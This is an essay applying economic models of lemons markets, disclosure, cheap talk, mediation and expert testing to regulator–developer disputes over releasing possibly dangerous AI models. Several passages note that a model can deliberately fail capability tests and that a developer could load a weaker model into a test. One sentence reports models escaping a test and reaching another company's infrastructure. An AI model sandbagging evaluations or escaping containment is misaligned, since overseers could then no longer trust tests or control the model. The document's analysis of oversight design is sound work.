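The classic account of this problem is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, and only the owner knows its quality. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars with quality below 1 offer them for sale. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. The same thing happens at every price, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

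Akerlof pointed out that trade would resume if the owners knew as little as the buyers. The average car would be worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so any price in between would suit both. Trade fails in his market because the owners know more. Shared ignorance would not help in the running example, where a developer as ignorant as the regulator would still be asking it to accept an expected harm of 11 for a benefit of 10. There is something to gain in that case only if somebody finds out how dangerous each model is.

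Akerlof considered only trade at a single market price. Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Roger Myerson in 1985 worked out what any voluntary procedure can achieve without a subsidy. As Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) present the result in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, all the worthwhile trades can go ahead only if the buyer's average valuation is at least as high as the highest valuation any seller might have. Akerlof's market fails this condition, because the buyer's average is 1.5 and the highest seller's valuation is 2. Ausubel and colleagues add that no such procedure produces any trade at all in a market like his.

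This is much worse than the loss from hidden private values. In the uniform example of the last section, the best procedure still secured 84% of the possible gain, and a fixed price would have secured all of it if both sides had been certain that a deal was worthwhile. In Akerlof's market no trade takes place, even though everyone is certain that every trade is worthwhile.

Research on war makes a similar comparison in a setting closer to a standoff with a government. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study two countries that dispute a prize worth 1. Each country's expected payoff from war is its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting, and either can reject a settlement up to the end. Suppose first that both know the odds but neither knows the other's cost. If one side has a 60% chance of winning, a 60–40 split is better than war for both, whatever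 their costs. Neither gains by bluffing about its cost, because the split does not depend on anything they say.

Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose the first country's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%, and only the second country knows the exact figure. At its strongest, the second country has a 70% chance of winning and will accept no less than 0.7 minus the damage it would suffer in a war. A weaker version would claim to be the strongest if that brought a better share, so a settlement that always prevents war has to give every version the same share. The first country, which expects to win half the time, wants at least 0.5 minus the damage it would suffer. The two demands add up to 1.2 minus the combined damage, so a prize of 1 can satisfy both only if that damage is at least 0.2. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the damage is smaller, no bargaining procedure can guarantee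 peace.

In a release dispute, the cost of war corresponds to what each side loses in a standoff, such as revenue or political standing. Fixed terms can work even when these losses are secret. A hidden capability is more like hidden military strength, since it changes what the other side stands to lose. The parallel is loose, though, because a country's strength matters if talks fail, while a model's danger matters mainly if they succeed and the developer releases it.

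The remedies differ too. Some peaceful settlement is always better than war for both countries, so a rich third party can prevent the war by paying enough to close the gap between their demands. In the running example, an outsider could also end the standoff by paying the regulator 1 for every model it approves, but this wouldn't improve the regulator's decisions. It would approve every model, including the dangerous ones, and society would lose 1 on average.

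### Why the developer does not simply prove its case

A developer with a safe model loses 10 when the regulator blocks it, so it has good reason to offer proof. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how strong this incentive can be when a seller can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the buyer knows the seller has the evidence.

Suppose models come in four equally common grades, which cause harm of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The regulator sets stricter terms the more harm it expects, and each developer has evidence of its model's grade that the regulator can check.

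1. If every developer stays silent, the regulator expects harm of 5 and sets terms to match. These are too strict for a developer whose model causes only 2, so it shows its evidence.
2. The developers still silent have models that cause 4, 6 or 8, and the regulator now expects 6 from them. The developer at 4 therefore does better by showing its evidence.
3. Silence now implies an average of 7, so the developer at 6 comes forward as well.
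4. Only the worst model is left, and the regulator treats silence as proof that the harm is 8.

Economists call this unravelling. In the running example it takes one step. Developers whose models are safe prove it, and the regulator takes silence from the others as a sign of danger and blocks their models. Society recovers the whole gain of 4 without an expert or a bargaining procedure.

The same suspicion applies to a partial disclosure. A regulator that read Anthropic's 12 June statement this way would have suspected an omission, and the statement did omit the exploit code that Fable 5 had written. But Anthropic says weaker models could write the same code, so the regulator could still have overestimated how much the omission mattered.

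### Why good news is hard to prove

The developer in a dispute over a dangerous capability has to show that its model *cannot* do something. No demonstration can establish that, because testers may have used the wrong prompts, given up too early or lacked a tool that an attacker will have. Most sellers want to show that their product can do something, which they can demonstrate, as a carmaker can demonstrate a car's top speed on a track.

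Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build this asymmetry into a theory of how to set incentives for AI systems whose abilities are unknown. They write that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited", meaning that a system can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its abilities.

This reverses the unravelling argument. A developer with a dangerous model could prove the danger by demonstrating an attack, but it doesn't want to. A developer with a safe model wants to prove its model is safe but can only show a record of failed attempts, and a developer with a dangerous model can produce much the same record by trying less hard. The regulator therefore learns little from either record and still expects harm of about 11.

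Failed attempts to find the dangerous capability are still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a search finds the capability in one in five of the models that have it, and never reports it in a model that doesn't. If the search finds nothing, the regulator's expected harm falls from 11 to exactly 10, so a clean result from any more thorough search would justify a release. If the search finds the capability in nine in ten of the models that have it, the expected harm after a clean result is about 3.6. In this example, even a mediocre test could justify a release, provided the regulator knew how good the test was.

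That proviso is hard to meet when the developer runs the test. The developer wants a clean result, so it has a reason to search lightly and describe the search as thorough. The regulator can check the results far more easily than the effort behind them. If it suspects that the developer's search would have found fewer than one dangerous model in five, it keeps blocking, even when the developer did search hard.

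### The reward for not looking

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that the developer has evidence. In a 1985 paper on what company managers disclose to investors, Ronald Dye showed that if some managers have no news, investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news, and so no longer assume the worst when a manager stays silent.

To see the effect on its own, suppose a test does settle whether a model is safe. Suppose also that the regulator is more optimistic than in the running example and thinks 80 models in 100 are safe. Without evidence, the regulator would expect harm of 5.6 and approve a release.

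If half of the developers now test their models, 40 find that their models are safe and say so, while 10 find that theirs are dangerous and say nothing. Of the other 50, 10 have dangerous models without knowing it. In total, 60 developers are silent and 20 of them have dangerous models, so the expected harm is 8. The regulator still approves the silent developers, including the 10 that know their models are dangerous.

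| Share of developers that test | Silent developers, out of 100 | Expected harm from a silent developer | Regulator's decision on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.6 | Release |
| Half | 60 | 8 | Release |
| Three-quarters | 40 | 11 | Block |
| All | 20 | 20 | Block |

As long as the regulator approves models whose developers report nothing, testing benefits a developer only if it would act on a bad result. A good result gets it an approval it would have had anyway, and a bad one creates a record that an employee might leak or a court might demand. A company that cares mostly about the launch would therefore rather not test. Even if nobody ever lies, some dangerous models are released because their developers chose not to find out how dangerous they were.

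If the law requires developers to test their models, a silent developer can't use a lack of testing as an excuse, so the regulator can treat its silence as a sign of bad results. A legal duty to test doesn't solve the problem of proving that a capability is absent. A developer that can choose how thoroughly to test can comply with the law and still learn very little.

A responsible developer may also withhold detailed evidence about what a model can do to a computer network, even when the results are reassuring, because that evidence may help an attacker. A regulator that punishes all silence would penalise this caution too.

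### Test first, then decide

In the cases so far, the developer knows how dangerous the model is and hides it. Developers may also sincerely expect less harm than the public does, and the regulator may not know how much less. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies this case. Its developers hold private beliefs about how much harm a product will do to society. These beliefs range from no harm to as much as the public expects.

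Economists would usually propose a tax equal to the damage. A tax that the government collects after the damage occurs works well as long as the developer and the public agree about the risk. But a developer that expects no damage also expects to pay no tax, so it releases the model too readily. Limited liability makes this worse, because even a realistic developer ignores any damage beyond what it can be made to pay.

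The government could instead charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. An optimistic developer would still want to run trials on too many people, because it expects the trials to go well and lead to a profitable launch. To correct for this, the tax has to depend on how optimistic the developer is. But if the government asked the developer about its beliefs, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to lower its tax.

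Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule does better. In the first stage, the regulator approves the product at once if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator requires a trial and caps the number of users. The cap is higher when the trial is likely to yield useful information and lower when each extra user adds a lot of expected harm. In the second stage, everyone sees the trial results, and the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

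The cap on trial users achieves the best possible outcome in the theoretical model without anyone having to learn what the developer believes. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the public and mostly ignores the harm to others, so it wants at least as many trial users as the regulator allows and goes up to the cap whatever it believes. The government could get the same result with a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient choice, or with a large enough subsidy for those that made it, but either would work almost like a cap.

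The running example shows why a trial can be worthwhile even if it will probably not reveal whether the model is safe. Suppose a tenth of the eventual users get the model first, and that both benefit and harm shrink in proportion. Full release would cause an average loss of 1, so the trial would cause a tenth of that, or 0.1. If the trial reveals whether the model is safe, the regulator can then secure the average gain of 4. The trial is worth running if it has more than one chance in 40 of revealing this.

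Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a scheme that lets firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the decision to restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners first also look a little like the first stage.

Dangerous capabilities fit the model less well than financial products do. Harm may not shrink in proportion to the number of users, because one skilled attacker among a thousand trial users could do most of the damage. The model also assumes that the regulator can reverse a release, but a regulator cannot recall a stolen copy of an AI system or undo an attack on a hospital. Guerreiro and colleagues use "beta testing" to mean both trials on ordinary users and red-teaming, in which hired experts look for weaknesses.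 For an AI system that might help someone attack a power grid, private red-teaming seems a much better first stage.

The result also depends on the trial's findings being public. The analysis assumes that nobody can hide a bad result, search lightly or avoid looking. The two-stage rule therefore deals with a developer that is too optimistic, but a dishonest developer that ran its own tests could still defeat the rule.

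### What an outsider would have to supply

In the example with 80 safe models in 100, an outsider could help a great deal just by certifying that a developer had run a conclusive test, without seeing the result. If the developer then stayed silent about the result, the regulator could infer that the model was dangerous and block it.

Real tests are not conclusive, so the regulator also needs to know how thorough they were. An outsider who chose the tests, or at least watched them, could estimate whether they would probably have found the capability if the model had it. A list of failed attempts needs that estimate to be useful as evidence. The outsider would need enough access to the model to form an independent view, and no stake in the model passing. The outsider could also study the details of an attack in private and report only the conclusion, so the developer could prove its case without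 publishing anything dangerous.

In Akerlof's account, merchants fill this gap in ordinary markets. They can tell good merchandise from bad and guarantee its quality, and they can earn up to the difference between what the merchandise is worth to the buyer and what it is worth to the seller. In the running example, an expert who could always tell safe models from dangerous ones, and whom the regulator believed, would create an average gain of 4 per model. A developer would pay up to 10 for a finding that got its model released, even if the model was dangerous and the finding false.

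## What a mediator without information of its own can do

Suppose the developer and the regulator in the running example ask a mediator for help. The mediator cannot test models and has no inside sources. It can question the developer in private, keep the answers to itself, and recommend a decision that the regulator is free to ignore.

The mediator's probability of recommending release may depend on whether the developer says its model is safe or dangerous. If one answer makes release more likely to be recommended, every developer gives that answer, because release is worth 10 to it whichever model it has. The mediator is therefore as likely to recommend release for a dangerous model as for a safe one. The regulator learns nothing from the recommendation, still expects a harm of 11 against a benefit of 10, and blocks every model. Longer talks or stricter confidentiality would not help, because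 a developer with a dangerous model can always behave exactly as one with a safe model would.

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the same negative result for direct conversation. If the sender always wants the same action, its messages are uninformative in every equilibrium. A mediator who relies on what the parties say can help only if different types rank at least two possible outcomes, or gambles between them, differently.

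### How liability could separate the types

Liability for harm can create such a difference. If developers paid a share *s* of the harm they caused, release would be worth 10 − 2*s* to a developer with a safe model and 10 − 20*s* to one with a dangerous model. The second figure is negative when *s* is above one half. At 60%, for example, the two developers would get 8.8 and −2, so the one with the dangerous model would have no reason to lie. Liability for a tenth of the harm, which was enough to make a cash charge work in the last section, is not enough here. Release would still be worth 8 to the developer with the dangerous model, and it would face no penalty for lying.

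Few developers could expect to pay for half the damage from a catastrophic attack, because a company's liability is limited and the victims would have to trace the attack to its model.

Even if liability were that strict, a mediator would not help, because a developer that expects to lose 2 from a release will hold the model back without being asked. More generally, a mediator never improves on direct talk when the regulator can only allow or block a release. Either all developers want the same decision, and the regulator learns nothing from what they say, or they want different decisions and can tell the regulator directly.

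A mediator becomes useful when there is a middle option. A developer with a dangerous model might prefer a restricted release to a full one because of liability, but fear that if the developer admits the danger, the regulator will block the model altogether.

### A message that may get lost

Roger Myerson devised an example with this structure, and *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives its payoffs. The table below relabels his two states of the world as a safe and a dangerous model, and his three actions as decisions about release. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the regulator's.

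| | Safe model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Restricted release | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Block | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

A model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A regulator with no other information chooses a restricted release, which gives it 2, because blocking the model or releasing it fully would give it 1.5 on average. The regulator would do better if developers told the truth, but a developer that admitted its model was dangerous would be blocked and get 0. If it claimed the model was safe and the regulator believed it, it would get a full release and a payoff of 1. Developers with dangerous models therefore lie, the regulator ignores what developers say, and every model gets a restricted release.

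Now suppose the developer can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and half of all pigeons are shot down on the way. The developer sends a pigeon only if its model is safe. If a pigeon arrives, the regulator knows the model is safe and allows a full release. If none arrives, there is a one in three chance that the model is safe and the pigeon was lost. A restricted release then gives the regulator a payoff of 2, the same as blocking, so it has no reason to block. A developer with a dangerous model gets 2 by staying silent and only 1.5 on average by sending a pigeon, so it stays silent. The regulator's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 and the developer's from 1 to 1.5.

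When developers send messages by pigeon and some pigeons get lost, the regulator cannot treat silence as a confession. This protects developers who stay silent. A mediator can provide the same protection by asking the developer about its model and, if the developer says it is safe, passing that claim to the regulator only half of the time.

This also works in the running example, given the right level of liability and the option of a restricted release. Suppose developers pay for 40% of the harm, and a restricted release brings a benefit of 5 and causes harm of 1 if the model is safe and 6 if it is dangerous. A developer with a dangerous model gets 2.6 from a restricted release, 2 from a full release and nothing if the regulator blocks it. Without useful communication, the regulator restricts every model, for an average net gain of 1.5. With a mediator who passes on half of the claims, the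 average gain is 2.5, compared with 4 if the regulator knew everything. Passing on three-quarters of the claims would raise it to 3. If the mediator passed on more than that, silence would become such a strong sign of danger that the regulator would block silent developers, and those with dangerous models would go back to lying.

Developers cannot add this noise themselves. *Mediated Talk*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a case in which both sides would gain from a message that is right only two-thirds of the time. But without a mediator, the sender would rather send the accurate message every time than randomise. In the running example, too, a developer with a safe model would send a second message if it thought the first had been lost.

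The mediator therefore has to stick to the plan even when it seems perverse. It will sometimes know that a model is safe, because the developer had no reason to lie, and still let the regulator restrict it. If it reported every claim to the regulator, or if the regulator later obtained its notes, the next developer with a dangerous model would lie. Even a mediator that sticks to the plan can fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody takes its messages seriously.

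### How far apart the two sides are

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows how the value of a mediator depends on the size of the disagreement. In its model, one party knows a fact, the other makes a decision, and neither can pay the other. In a dispute over an AI release, the decision is how much access to allow, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everyone. Only the developer knows what level the regulator would choose if it knew the facts, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The developer's ideal level is always higher by *b*, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

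A developer with a more dangerous model thus wants less access than one with a safer model, a difference missing from the running example. The table shows how much of the regulator's loss from ignorance each procedure can remove. The percentages follow from Goltsman and colleagues' formulas.

| Extra access the developer wants (*b*) | Direct talk | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 64% | 90% |
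| 0.25 | Less than 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | Less than 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator when *b* is 1/8 or less, but no finite conversation does as well when *b* is between 1/8 and 1/2. The mediator's advantage is tiny just above 1/8, though, and it shrinks toward zero as *b* approaches 1/2, where even the best mediator achieves very little. Above 1/2, even an arbitrator can do no better than impose the same decision whatever the developer says.

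The mediator again adds noise. Take *b* = 0.25, and suppose that developers whose proper level is below 1/6 admitted it. The regulator would allow them 1/12, the average for their group, and would allow the rest 7/12. A developer whose proper level is just below 1/6 wants about 5/12, which is closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, so it would exaggerate. The best mediator instead recommends 1/4 for everyone in the low group and for a randomly chosen one in ten of the others. These extra developers raise the average proper level among those recommended 1/4 to exactly 1/4, so the regulator is willing to follow the recommendation. That level is also high enough that nobody in the low group gains by exaggerating.

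An arbitrator does better than a mediator because the regulator has to obey it. The best arbitration rule lets the developer choose any level of access up to a cap of 1 − *b*, and adds no noise.

These thresholds depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, especially that both sides know exactly how far apart they are. The broader pattern, that mediators are most useful when the parties disagree moderately, seems more likely to hold in real disputes. A company that wants full release whatever its tests show is too far from the regulator's position for anything to help.

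### Hidden strength and hidden costs

A mediator can do more when both sides have private information. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study two parties who can either divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it. Each party is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. In a release dispute, the fight might be a lawsuit, and strength might be the quality of a side's legal case.

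In an invented example of how their mediator works, half of all parties are strong, and a fight destroys 30% of the prize. A strong party always beats a weak one, and evenly matched parties each have a 50% chance of winning. A strong party therefore gets 0.7 of the prize from fighting a weak one, but an average of 0.35 from fighting another strong one.

If the parties talk directly and honestly, a strong party that learns its opponent is weak will not accept less than 0.7. A reward that large tempts weak parties to claim to be strong. Deterring them requires talks to break down 80% of the time when both parties claim to be strong. Both are strong in a quarter of disputes, so 20% of all disputes end in a fight.

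A mediator who meets each side privately can reduce that to 12.5%. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator proposes a 0.7–0.3 split in five-eighths of cases and an equal split in the rest. When both claim strength, it proposes an equal split in half of cases and walks away in the rest. A strong party that is offered an equal split can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. The opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak, so the strong party would get 0.5 on average from a fight, the same as the offer, and it accepts. A weak party now gains less by claiming strength, so the mediator needs fewer breakdowns to keep weak parties honest.

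An arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement could do no better than 12.5% either. Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model, provided that the mediator is unbiased, keeps secrets and walks away when the plan requires it. They argue that mediation may be no better than direct talk if the mediator can't commit to walking away. This could be a serious problem in a dispute between a government and a large AI company, where a mediator would be under heavy pressure to produce a deal. Their comparison with direct talk covers only conversations in which the parties meet once and speak at the same time.

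Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a different kind of secret. The parties know each side's odds of winning a fight, but not how much the fight would hurt the other side. Fey and Ramsay prove that if either side can always refuse a settlement and fight, a mediator who relies on the parties for information can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking to each other.

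In their example, one country makes a single offer to another over a prize worth 1. The first country has a 40% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 0.1. The second country's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first country could ask for 0.5 of the prize, which the second would always accept, or for 0.9, which the second would accept only if its cost were high. The larger demand brings 0.6 on average, so the first country makes it, and war follows half the time. A mediator could ask the second country about its cost. If the answer affects what the first country hears, and so what it demands, a high-cost country will claim that its cost is low. If the answer has no effect, the second country has no reason to lie, but the first learns nothing.

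One such secret in June was how badly Anthropic needed Fable 5 back. A mediator who simply asked the company would have been told that it could wait.

Fey and Ramsay also looked for this effect in data on disputes between states. An earlier analysis of 688 disputes had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlements. When Fey and Ramsay separated out the mediators who only carried information, they found that these mediators had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This fits the theorem, but it is fairly weak evidence because mediators may well get the harder cases.

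All of these results assume that each party knows from the start what a settlement is worth to it. Gottardi and Mezzetti drop that assumption in *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024). Their mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helping each one privately learn that value while also proposing terms. They find that this can always lead to an efficient settlement, which a one-off procedure cannot guarantee. This kind of mediation might suit the first days of a release dispute, when a company does not yet know how hard a fix will be. It would not help with a danger that the company already knows about and wants to hide.

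The theory also leaves out misunderstanding. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* promotes the company's own mediation services, and was written after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. It argues that mediators can translate between disciplines that use the same words differently, and can secure commitments about future testing. That is plausible, and a patient mediator might have saved time in June, when the two sides were partly answering different questions. But the proposal includes joint sessions with neutral experts, and JAMS accepts that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation.

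### Disclosure on conditions

Parties can do without a mediator if they can show each other evidence. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021), a buyer and a seller exchange verifiable information before the seller names a price. For example, the buyer could show a rival supplier's quote and the seller its raw material costs. The best such conversation either reaches an efficient trade after a finite number of rounds or keeps improving the outcome for as long as it continues. Two rounds are enough if the buyer has only two possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because neither side can lie about the evidence it has agreed to produce.

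However, evidence can reveal more than the disputed fact. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prevent a war by letting foreign inspectors confirm the strength of its army. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack, so the first country keeps them out. A developer whose test records contain trade secrets has a similar worry.

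In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party makes a conditional commitment that the other can read. Each promises to disclose what it knows and carry out an agreed plan, but only if the other has made a matching promise. A party that has not made one gets no information and faces a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each party, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure while being punished. That includes the efficient outcome in the running example, where developers with safe models get 10 and those with dangerous models get nothing, which is no worse than if the regulator blocked them for refusing to take part.

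They also show how computer programs could make these commitments. Two programs that each decide by simulating the other might never finish. To prevent this, each program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems can yet make commitments this strong and this transparent. Their proof also assumes that a party can withhold its type but cannot disclose a false one. That is reasonable for facts that inspectors can check directly, such as the number of tanks in a depot. But even if a developer hands over its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can tell by reading them whether the model is dangerous, for example whether it could break into a power grid.

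### Bargaining inside secure hardware

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose a way to make disclosure conditional using existing hardware. In their scenario, an inventor has to show an idea to an investor to sell it, but the investor could then use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The agents examine the invention and bargain over the price. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

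Suppose the inventor could realise 40% of the invention's value alone. Without protection it would disclose nothing, and the other 60% would be lost. Inside the hardware it can disclose everything, and the agents split the extra value equally, so the inventor gets 70% and the investor 30%. The arrangement can work even if the agents make some mistakes. In one example, with inventions worth between 0 and 1, the investor still profits on average until its agent's payment errors reach 0.4, or 0.6 if the agent's budget is capped.

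Stephenson and colleagues mostly assume that the hardware is secure, but note that attackers sometimes break into it. They suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so a thief would need several to collude. This protects inventions up to a certain value, but the weights of a leading AI model could well be worth more.

In a dispute over a dangerous capability, the harder problem is checking what goes into the hardware. The developer could load a weaker model than the one it plans to release, so someone would have to confirm that the two are the same. The scheme also requires the agents to assess the invention accurately. They can try out an invention that is supposed to work, but a model can fail a test on purpose, and sealing the hardware doesn't make that any harder.

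Cryptographic methods that prove selected facts about a secret have a related weakness, because the selection can mislead. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. A developer could likewise prove that its model failed every test on a list and leave out the tests it would pass. To avoid this, the regulator's agent would have to choose and run the tests itself, but it would then have its own evidence and be working as an expert.

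## What an expert's own finding adds

An expert examines the model itself, so a developer with a dangerous model can no longer hide the danger just by giving the same answers as a developer with a safe one. Suppose an honest expert examines each model in the running example and reports it as safe or dangerous. The report is correct with probability *q* for both kinds of model. The value of *q* depends on the expert's methods and access, but for now we assume that both sides know it.

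### What a report is worth

Half of the models are safe. If the regulator follows the report, it releases a share *q* of these, for a net gain of 8 each. It also releases the share 1 − *q* of dangerous models that the expert passes by mistake, at a loss of 10 each. The average gain per model is

4*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 5.

A perfect expert recovers the whole gain of 4. An expert who is right 90% of the time recovers 3.1, because blocking a tenth of the safe models reduces the gain by 0.4 on average and releasing a tenth of the dangerous ones reduces it by 0.5.

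If *q* is below 5/9, or about 56%, following the report does more harm than good, and the regulator should keep blocking every model. An expert who is right 55% of the time provides some information, but even after that expert reports that a model is safe, the expected harm of allowing it is 10.1, more than the benefit of 10. The report therefore never changes the decision and has no value to the regulator.

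Missed dangers also matter more than false alarms. A ten-percentage-point cut in the share of dangerous models that go undetected adds 0.5 to the average gain, while the same cut in the false alarm rate adds 0.4. The difference is small because the example assumes that a dangerous model causes harm of only 20. If the harm were 200, missed dangers would matter far more than false alarms.

### When a report matters most

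The value of an expert also depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous. Without an expert, the regulator releases every model if *p* is below 4/9 and blocks every model if it is above. When *p* is below 4/9, a perfect expert lets the regulator block the dangerous models, which is worth 10*p*. When *p* is above 4/9, the expert lets it release the safe ones, which is worth 8(1 − *p*). The two values are equal at *p* = 4/9, where the regulator would otherwise be undecided and a perfect expert is worth the most, about 4.44.

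| Chance that a model is dangerous | Decision without an expert | Value of a perfect expert | Value of an expert with *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 20% | Release | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| 44% (4/9) | Either | 4.44 | 3.56 |
| 50% | Block | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 80% | Block | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | Block | 0.8 | 0 |

When the regulator puts the chance of danger at exactly 4/9, any expert who does better than a coin toss is useful. The more certain the regulator is, the more accurate an expert has to be to change its mind. A regulator that thinks 90% of models are dangerous gains nothing from an expert who is right 90% of the time, because a clean report only lowers the chance of danger to 50%, and the expected harm is then 11 again. Officials who dismiss a good expert's reassurance may therefore be reasoning correctly from a very pessimistic initial estimate. If so, the dispute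 should be about that estimate, and a second examination of the same quality might help more than debating the first.

### Betting on the report

Besides informing the regulator, the expert's report can give the developer a reason to reveal what it knows.

Suppose the developer can claim before the examination that its model is safe. It expects the report to confirm this claim with probability *q* if the model is safe, but only 1 − *q* if the model is dangerous. The two types of developer therefore value a bet on the report differently, even though they value release equally. The regulator can attach such a bet to every claim of safety by rewarding the developer if the report confirms the claim and fining it if the report contradicts the claim.

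Let *G* be what a developer would gain from a false claim that the regulator believed. The bet should cost an honest developer nothing on average, and it should cancel the liar's gain:

- honest developer: *q* × reward − (1 − *q*) × fine = 0
- liar: *G* + (1 − *q*) × reward − *q* × fine = 0

From the first equation, the reward is the fine multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*. Putting that into the second gives

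- fine = *Gq*/(2*q* − 1)
- reward = *G*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)

With *G* = 10 and *q* = 0.9, the fine is 11.25 and the reward is 1.25. An honest developer wins 1.25 nine times out of ten and loses 11.25 the other time, so it breaks even. A liar gains 10 from the release but loses an average of 10 on the bet. Slightly higher stakes would make lying a net loss.

| Expert's accuracy | Reward for a confirmed claim | Fine for a contradicted claim |
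|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 10.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.51 | 245 | 255 |

In the running example the reward is helpful but not essential, because a developer with a safe model gains 10 from release and can afford to lose a little on the bet. A fine of 11.11 with no reward would also deter lying, and honest developers would pay 1.11 on average. The reward matters more for developers with safe models but small profits, who might otherwise not take part.

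### Three ways to combine the claim and the report

A regulator whose expert has an accuracy of 0.9 could ignore the developer and follow the expert's report. It could instead release a model only if the developer claims it is safe and the expert agrees, and fine the developer when the expert disagrees. Or it could release every model that its developer claims is safe, and use the expert's report only to settle the full bet.

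| | Report alone | Claim and report must agree | Claim decides, with the full bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe models that go out | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of dangerous models that go out | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine for a contradicted claim | None | At least 1.11 | 11.25 |
| Reward for a confirmed claim | None | None | 1.25 |
| Average gain | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4 |

Requiring agreement removes the losses from missed dangers, because developers with dangerous models no longer apply, and it needs only a small fine. A false claim leads to release only when the expert also makes a mistake, which happens one time in ten, so the claim is worth 1 to the developer on average. A fine of 1.11 in the other nine cases cancels that gain. The full bet also removes the losses from false alarms, but it needs a fine ten times as large because a developer that lies gets its model released every time.

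The claim adds most when the expert is inaccurate. With an expert accuracy of 0.55, the report alone brings no gain, but requiring the claim and the report to agree brings an average gain of 2.2, with a fine of about 8.2.

The full bet is best in theory, but it requires a regulator to release a model that an expert has just called dangerous. The logic is sound, because if only developers with safe models claim safety, an expert who contradicts such a claim must be mistaken. But an official would probably struggle to explain this to a legislature. The rule that requires agreement has a similar problem, since the regulator must block a model that it could infer is safe, but nobody is likely to criticise it for that.

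A better reason to prefer agreement is that developers can be sincerely wrong. Suppose that some share of honest safety claims are about models that are in fact dangerous, and that the expert's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If that share is above about 8%, a regulator should block the model when an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 contradicts the developer, even if the regulator is sure that the developer believes its own claim. For a model with new capabilities, an error rate of 8% does not seem high.

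A claim needs to be specific for an expert to test it and a developer to bet on the result. An expert with the Amazon report could probably have tested within days whether other public models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and Anthropic could have bet on the answer. A claim that a model is "safe" gives an expert much less to test.

### Theorems on correlated information

The bet works because the developer's private information is correlated with the expert's report. Economists discovered how powerful such correlation is in the 1980s, mostly by studying auctions. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) considered bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. A company bidding for drilling rights, for example, may expect its rivals to value them highly if its own geological survey looks good.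 The seller can require each bidder's offer to include a side bet on what the rivals will bid. Cremer and McLean worked out when such bets can be designed so that the seller expects to earn as much as if it had known what every bidder was willing to pay.

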